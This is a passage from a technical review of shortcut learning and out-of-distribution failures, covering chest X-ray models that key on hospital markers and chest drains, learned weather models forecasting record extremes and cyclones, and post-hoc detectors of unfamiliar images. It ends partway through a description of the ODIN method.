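In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first test of whether X-ray models still work at other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained DenseNet-121 networks to find signs of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks films with pneumonia above films without it.

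| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital. The model trained on pooled films scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In most of the mixed set's pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, so a model can order them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking films by hospital alone gives 0.861.

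A network can easily recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from. One trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. It used the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to distinguish left from right. Hiding the marker would not have been enough, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated films taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used different makes of portable scanner, and the emergency department's films had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained at one hospital can learn to use where a film was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

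To find out whether pneumonia models use such information, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the AUROC was 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in the first score, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 films there showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The experiment shows most clearly that a shortcut can inflate a test score without making the model better at finding disease.

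### Recognising the treatment

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model trained on the NIH films. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the films with a collapsed lung showed one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. But untreated patients most need a diagnosis, because a collapsed lung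 can be fatal without treatment.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the films show a collapsed lung, and drains appear in 80% of those films and 5% of the others. The rule "drain means disease" is then right on

$$0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.95=87.5\%$$

of the films. Now apply it to patients who have not yet had treatment, so that no film with a collapsed lung shows a drain, and leave the other films as they were. The accuracy is $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.95=47.5\%$. All the correct answers are for patients without the disease, and the rule finds none of the patients who have it.

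A model that also uses the appearance of the lung can still fail. In the training films, the absence of a drain multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by $0.20/0.95$, or about 0.21. If the appearance of the lung alone suggests odds of three to one (75%), and is independent of the drain once the diagnosis is known, the combined odds are 0.63 to one (39%), and the model would classify the film as normal. This calculation is correct for the training data, and more data of the same kind would only confirm it. Among untreated patients, however, a missing drain is almost no evidence against a collapsed lung.

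Testing at a second hospital may not reveal this error, because patients with chest drains tend to have collapsed lungs there too. Zech and colleagues warned that models that rely on such signs may generalise well but have little clinical value.

### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual method. Their first dataset combined 408 films of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 films of other patients from NIH, so any difference between the two sources also completely separated the patients with COVID-19 from those without. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of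 Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish films with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had just as large a gap, so making the model smaller would not have removed it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant is an unlikely cause.

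They also altered the films directly. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first patient and rose by 13.85 for the second, whose odds were therefore multiplied by about a million. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. This shows that a marker can greatly change a prediction, though one pair cannot show how often markers decide the answer.

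The half of the performance that remained in Spain was only partly due to signs of disease. At both sites, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and either could be related to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19, and that a good result at another hospital does not rule out shortcuts.

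### Training data that leave the choice open

In the drain example, the most accurate model for the training data has to use the drain. In the COVID-19 datasets, by contrast, a network that diagnosed perfectly from the lungs and one that identified only the source of the film would both have been right every time, so nothing in the training data favours the first. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The model a developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters.

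If every good model has to use a shortcut because of the training data, models trained with different random seeds should all fail in the same way. To separate the two faults, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices like the seed and scored equally on ordinary tests. They then gave the models stress tests, which check for particular weaknesses. A stress test may compare subgroups, change the source of the data, or alter one feature of an input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Results on the stress tests varied widely between models in computer vision, medical imaging, language and the prediction of risk from patient records.

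This variation is partly good news, because some models avoid a given weakness without losing ordinary accuracy. But these models cannot be identified from their ordinary scores, and training does not reliably produce them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that standard training can use spurious features even in tasks that are easy to learn without them.

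### Groups on which better models do worse

Models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This seems to contradict the idea that shortcuts are a serious problem, since shortcuts might be expected to make the models with the best ordinary accuracy do badly elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern can result from averaging over different kinds of image. They trained 1,800 networks of many designs on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether a film showed any abnormality. They then tested the networks on 71,433 films from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, which came from another institution. Across the networks, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar films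 was 0.85.

Their method, OODSelect, searches the unfamiliar films for a subset on which this relation reverses. Let $a$ be the list of the networks' accuracies on familiar films, and let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if network $i$ is right on unfamiliar film $j$ and 0 if it is wrong. The method looks for a choice $s$ of exactly $S$ films that solves

$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\Big(a,\ \tfrac{1}{S}Zs\Big),\qquad s_j\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_j s_j=S.$$

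There are far too many subsets to try them all, so Salaudeen and colleagues let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, added a penalty when the total differed from $S$, and improved the choice in small steps. They used 60% of the networks to choose the films, 20% to tune the procedure, and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. For comparison, they also chose two other sets of films, one at random and one made up of the films that the most networks got wrong.

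| Films chosen | OODSelect | Random films | Hardest films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The correlation was still clearly negative in a subset of 55,000 films, about 77% of the collection. In the other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was about half of the online comments, a quarter of the wildlife photographs and only 6% of the sketches. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

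Because the films were chosen after seeing the results, the reversal could be a chance pattern found by a large search. Testing on separate networks largely addresses this concern. If the better networks got a film wrong only by chance, the better networks in a new group should not also tend to get it wrong. Networks with related designs might share mistakes, so Salaudeen and colleagues also chose films using some families of networks and tested with others. The reversal became weaker but remained.

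However, the study did not hold out any films, so its result applies to new networks on the same films and gives little evidence about which new patients would be affected. The chosen group is also hard to recognise. 68% of its films had the label "Pleural Other", for certain conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the whole collection. Choosing the films that differ most from the training images did not find the reversal. A hospital could not use this study to decide which patients a model should not be used on.

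The size of the subset also exaggerates the number of patients for whom the better model is worse. Suppose models A and B are both right on 60 films out of 100. On ten others, A is right twice and B eight times. On the last 30, A is right 27 times and B 15 times. A is better overall, by 89 to 83, but B is better on the first 70 films, by 68 to 62, even though the models differ on at most ten of them. Films on which all the models agree hardly affect a correlation, so OODSelect can add them to make the subset larger. With a correlation of −0.46, the best model could also still do well on the subset. The claim that the best model could be the worst for 75% of patients is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

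Wrong labels might explain part of the reversal, since a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and lose a point. The negative correlation among the 10,000 hardest films is consistent with this. But general-purpose vision-language models, which Salaudeen and colleagues had not trained on these films, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected films, and wrong labels should have penalised the better ones too. Shortcuts learned from the training collections remain a plausible cause, although the study does not identify them. In the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of averaging. Another version has "often", but the evidence supports the more cautious wording.

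### Benchmarks on which shortcuts pay

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, usually by comparing data from several sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods on seven image collections and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. Either the methods do not work, or the tests cannot show their benefit.

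Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. For example, suppose a hospital has drains in a share $u$ of films with a collapsed lung and a share $v$ of the others. If the two classes are equally common, the drain rule's accuracy is $(u+1-v)/2$, which is better than guessing whenever $u>v$. If the new hospital has drains in 60% of films with a collapsed lung and 10% of the others, the rule still scores 75%, so a test there would reward the shortcut. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark can expose a shortcut only if the correlation reverses or becomes much weaker.

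Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, meets this condition. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in one part of the data, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that models that learned to use colour do well on the first two parts and very badly on the third. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that the shift does not penalise shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

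The absence of a line does not by itself make a benchmark good, since noisy labels can also remove the line. The OODSelect subsets have another weakness as tests. Their films were chosen because conventionally trained networks fail on them in a particular way, so a new method could look better merely by making different errors. The existing benchmarks also have a reasonable defence, because if a correlation holds everywhere a model will be used, ignoring it only lowers accuracy. A benchmark should therefore match the model's intended use. For example, a model meant to find untreated collapsed lungs should be tested on films from untreated patients.

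### Remedies and their evidence

The main remedies are applied before a model is in use, so they need not slow its answers. They mainly require labelled X-rays.

If developers know the shortcut, they can give different weights to groups of training films. In the drain example, 1,000 films with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without form groups of 800 (disease and drain), 200 (disease only), 50 (drain only) and 950 (neither). If each group counts equally, drains are as common with the disease as without it, and the drain rule is right half the time. But each of the 50 films then counts 19 times as much as each of the 950, so the result depends heavily on a few patients. Discarding films until the groups are equal leaves only 200 of the 2,000. A stricter method minimises the average loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

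$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides some evidence for balancing. Models that detect collapsed lungs performed significantly differently on men and women, and chest drains were not equally common in the two sexes. After the researchers balanced the films by the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant. But they balanced both the training and test films, so a change in the test's difficulty may partly explain the result. The experiment by Zech and colleagues also supports balancing, because equalizing pneumonia rates removed the gap between the familiar hospitals and Indiana. The gap closed mostly because the score at the familiar hospitals fell to a more realistic level.

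All this requires knowing the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records may list age and sex but not the sharpness of a film. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by sorting films according to the network's internal features. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the method found no useful separation. The 2026 study suggests that this happens because training tends to make a network's features less sensitive to differences in how an image was made.

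Training on data from several hospitals helps only if the hospital does not reveal the diagnosis. In the first table, the pooled model scored highest in Indiana, but there were so few cases of pneumonia that the advantage is uncertain. Pooling did not help with the COVID-19 datasets, where each source supplied only one diagnosis. Methods that make a network ignore the source cannot fix this, since they would also make it ignore the disease. Collecting the data carefully may help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect particular shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast gave away the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This does not rule out other shortcuts in those three collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest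 Radiographs* offers free software that checks large collections and picks out films for manual review, but such checks do not by themselves show that a model trained on the films will work at other hospitals.

A hospital can also test a model on its own patients before using it, but overall accuracy is not enough. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer models, which combine images and text, can also fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy. The groups that matter may be small, so finding enough cases can take a lot of work. A hospital needs about 100 untreated collapsed lungs to measure a model's detection rate for them to within ten percentage points. If one film in 100 shows a collapsed lung and a fifth of those are untreated, the hospital has to search about 50,000 films to find that many.

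One local test may not be enough either. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 model that had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of films from an institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set's collection period overlapped with the first's but ended 11 months later.

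## Fast weather forecasts and record-breaking weather

A weather service's archive contains no examples of a heatwave hotter than any on record, whereas a hospital can search its archive for examples of untreated collapsed lungs. A model that learns from past weather therefore has to extrapolate to forecast such a heatwave. Weather services have begun to use these models anyway, because they are much faster than physical simulations and usually at least as accurate.

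*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies that compared learned and physics-based models on extreme weather. Learned models mostly did better on extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones. Physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events and on record-breaking events, though there was less evidence on records. However, the review's formal search excluded preprints, and two studies from October 2026 found that newer learned models forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based system.

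### Replacing the equations with a network

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer solves the equations for air movement, heat and moisture in every cell, moves the clock forward by a few minutes and repeats the process until it reaches the day of interest. A learned model replaces these steps with a network $f_\theta$, which its developers train on pairs of past states, often six hours apart:

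$$\hat x_{t+6\,\text{h}} = f_\theta(x_t).$$

Each output becomes the next input, so 40 passes through the network give a ten-day forecast. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physical model.

On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Another version of AIFS produces 51 slightly different forecasts. According to ECMWF, it is over ten times faster than the physics-based system, with a similar energy saving.

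These savings apply only to the forecast. AIFS still starts from the IFS's estimate of the current atmosphere, so a weather centre that switched off its physical model would also lose the starting point for its learned model.

### Forecasts of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, made the first global comparison of learned and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records to beat. Counting each cell and time separately, they found 162,751 new records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind in 2020. Their main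 measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern, although no FuXi forecasts were available for that year.

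The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and they forecast too few records overall. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and its underestimation of heat and wind grew much less than the learned models' did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

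### Squared error and moderate forecasts

Part of the pattern could come from the way these models learn. GraphCast and similar models are deterministic, meaning that they give a single value for each place and time, and developers usually train them to minimise the average squared error. If $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $a$ the forecast, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-a\big)^2,$$

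which is smallest when the forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose today's conditions lead to 42°C in 30% of cases and 36°C in the other 70%, and the record is 40°C. A forecast of 37.8°C minimizes the expected squared error, at 7.6, compared with 25.2 for a forecast of 42°C. A model that minimizes this error and has learned both probabilities perfectly would therefore not forecast a record in these conditions. This smoothing would occur even if the training data contained thousands of days at 42°C. In a failure to extrapolate, by contrast, the model gives 42°C too low a probability because its training data contained no such days.

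Testing only on record days makes smoothing look worse. In the example, the forecast is 4.2 degrees too low whenever the record is broken, and the days on which it is 1.8 degrees too high are left out. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average can fall further short as the margin above the record grows. Suppose the forecast and its error are independent and normally distributed, and the forecast accounts for 90% of the variance in temperature. The forecast is then 0.8 degrees too low on average for days that turn out 8 degrees above normal, and 1.2 degrees too low for days that turn out 12 degrees above normal. Linear growth in the error is therefore weak evidence of a cap.

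However, smoothing alone does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, so it gives one possible outcome instead of an average. In the example, a simulation that produced 42°C at random in 30% of cases would be right on 30% of record days and six degrees too low on the rest. Its average shortfall would be 4.2 degrees, the same as the averaging model's, and its root mean square error would be higher (5.0 degrees against 4.2). HRES's advantage must come from something else, such as better information about the starting conditions, a tendency to produce extreme values, or the data used to score it.

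For temperature records, the ranking of the models can depend on the data used to score them. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, comparing every model with each reference in turn. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES against ERA5, but HRES beat all three against the operational estimate. Zhang and colleagues had also tried a common reference, but only the operational one. It is therefore unclear which kind of model comes closer to the real temperature. On observed wind records, HRES had the smaller error with either reference, so strong wind is the clearer weakness of these learned models.

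### Forecasting probabilities

Newer learned models avoid averaging by producing an ensemble. In weather forecasting, this usually means many runs with small differences, not several separately trained networks. The share of runs that exceed a record gives its probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with that of the IFS over land in 2022. For heat and wind, they scored each forecast only above the old record $u$:

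$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the observed value, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x$ is no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The average includes days without a record. On those days, any probability assigned to values above $u$ adds to the score, so exaggerating the risk does not improve the average.

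When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles' forecasts two days ahead were 18 to 34% better for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. At ten days, they were only 2 to 10% better for heat and 9 to 17% better for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the models scored 16 to 19% better, but a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast scored 29% worse.

Better scores did not always mean better forecasts of records. About 99% of the improvement in heat scores for WeatherNext 2, another Google model, came from cases in which no record was broken. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational estimate as the reference, the three models that start from ERA5 generally scored worse than the IFS ensemble at the threshold for record heat.

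Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that learned models had an advantage even against that estimate, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it. They tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast on heat in 2022, starting both from ECMWF's operational estimate. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record falls and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, the learned models' scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than those of the IFS ensemble. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast.

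A standard statistical correction to the IFS reduced the share of records it missed to between 9 and 16%. Many of the misses therefore came from a fault in the ensemble that could be corrected without a learned weather model. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and their Brier score was only 14% better than before the correction.

Each study covers only one year, but together they are good evidence against a general claim that learned models cannot forecast local records. They are weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a local record may resemble weather from another place that was in a model's global training data.

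### Removing strong storms from the training data

A direct test of extrapolation has to control the model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. Sun and colleagues created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the ERA5 training data for 1979 to 2015.

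The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data and almost all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after removing a random quarter but keeping the strong storms. They tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

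The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their intensity. The third underestimated it badly, and its forecast pressures barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm already stronger than those in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it predicted the storms' paths about as well as the version trained on all the data, and it was just as accurate on ordinary weather, so the problem did not show up in the standard scores.

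Smoothing cannot explain the difference, because the versions differed only in their training data, and the random deletion rules out the smaller amount of data. This is therefore much stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the comparison on local records, although it covers only one model and one kind of event. Removing three whole categories of storm may leave a wider gap in the training data than a forecaster would normally face.

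The training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, and training on the former did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean basin did help. Sun and colleagues trained other versions of the model with these storms removed from only one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast that the test storms in that basin would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the model trained on the full data. Overall they were worse, which may be because there were fewer strong storms in the training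 data.

### What many fast runs can add

Learned models make large ensembles practical. Sun and colleagues give a speed-up of 10,000 to 100,000 times for learned models in general, far more than ECMWF reports for its own system, though such ratios depend on the hardware, the resolution and the steps counted. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of 50 independent runs, but it will almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000.

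This works only if the model can produce the event. Sun and colleagues used the version trained without strong storms to make 5,100 forecasts of the test storms, starting from each storm's early phase. None reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using learned models in its forecasts in June 2025. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared forecast errors over 13 Atlantic storms that year. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. These figures were preliminary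 and left out ECMWF's model, a stronger rival. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes a broader analysis by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, who found that DeepMind's ensemble beat all other computer models on both path and intensity over the whole season.

Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm of that season, also tested forecasts of intensity. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, NHC forecasters relied largely on DeepMind's model to predict that Melissa would reach Category 5 when it was still a Category 1 hurricane with 80 mph winds. Melissa's winds later reached about 185 mph.

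KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted it would head towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but a DeepMind paper from August 2026 found a similar advantage on average. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

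Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared how well FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, and the IFS ensemble forecast the location and strength of tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location in about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But its peak winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. This is consistent with the seasonal results, because a model can have the smallest typical error and still forecast winds that are too weak on average.

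The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. FGN's winds were still too weak even after its developers trained it further on ECMWF's operational data. Better extrapolation would not correct an error that the model learned from its training data.

Cyclone paths are easier to learn because they depend mostly on common large-scale winds, but machine learning models can lose their advantage when a path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but not when cyclones made rare, sudden turns.

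### Hybrids and parallel use

Some hybrids use a network to correct or sharpen a physical simulation, and others use a learned forecast to guide one. Messori and colleagues found that such systems deliver some of the largest and most consistent gains on extremes, but they lose some of the speed of purely learned forecasts. A network that corrects a finished simulation saves no time, because the simulation still has to run. Replacing only parts of a physical model, such as its approximations of small-scale processes, may save some time while keeping the main equations.

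Another option is to add artificial extremes to the training data, which requires more computation during training but does not slow the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, the altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Zhang and colleagues report that FourCastNet forecasts tropical cyclones much better when its training data include strong storms. Simulated storms could supply these examples where they are missing, provided the model generating them is realistic.

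Weather services run both kinds of model, without waiting for a sign of difficulty before using the slower one. NHC forecasters, for example, blend the best models of each kind. For Isaias they favoured DeepMind's model, partly because it was more consistent from one run to the next.

The better choice can also depend on how much it costs a user to act on a warning. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was more useful where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, so it was more useful where protection was expensive.

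## Detecting unfamiliar images from a classifier's own outputs

A system that calls on a person or a slower model only for doubtful inputs has to recognise those inputs first. The method that takes the least extra computation is to use numbers the classifier already produces. Researchers call such a detector post-hoc, because a developer adds it to a trained network without retraining.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into 1,000 logits, one per class. This takes about four billion multiplications, almost all of them before the last layer. The symbol $h$ stands for the features, $z$ for the logits and $p$ for the softmax probabilities in the formulas below. A higher score $S$ here means a less familiar image, although many papers use the opposite sign.

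### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, uses the network's confidence:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = 1-\max_k p_k.$$

It assumes that a network spreads its probability over more classes when it does not recognise an image. The extra cost is negligible.

Softmax discards information that might help. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image logits of 9, 3 and 3, and another 4, −2 and −2. The differences between the logits are the same, so the top probability is 0.995 for both. The energy score keeps the overall level:

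$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The logarithm of the sum is about 9.0 for the first image and 4.0 for the second, so the second is more unusual by the energy score. The maximum logit would also separate them, since it is 9 for the first image and 4 for the second.

The overall level of the logits helps only if familiar images have higher logits, and training does not guarantee this because its loss depends only on the probabilities, which ignore that level. In practice, familiar images often produce stronger features and higher logits, but not in every network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that the maximum logit and the softmax score often perform similarly on small collections such as CIFAR-10, while the maximum logit can be much better on ImageNet. For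 CLIP, which matches images with text, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that softmax usually separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the maximum logit does.

Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others. This average is 6 for both images in the example, so LogitGap cannot separate them either. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax when the softmax temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit, exceeds $2(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. With 1,000 classes, the proof requires a temperature above 1,998. At such temperatures softmax is nearly flat and ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary use, and the experimental results are better evidence for LogitGap.

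ODIN, a method from 2017, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, it computes

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big),\qquad S_{\text{ODIN}} = 1-\max_k p_k(\tilde x;T).$$

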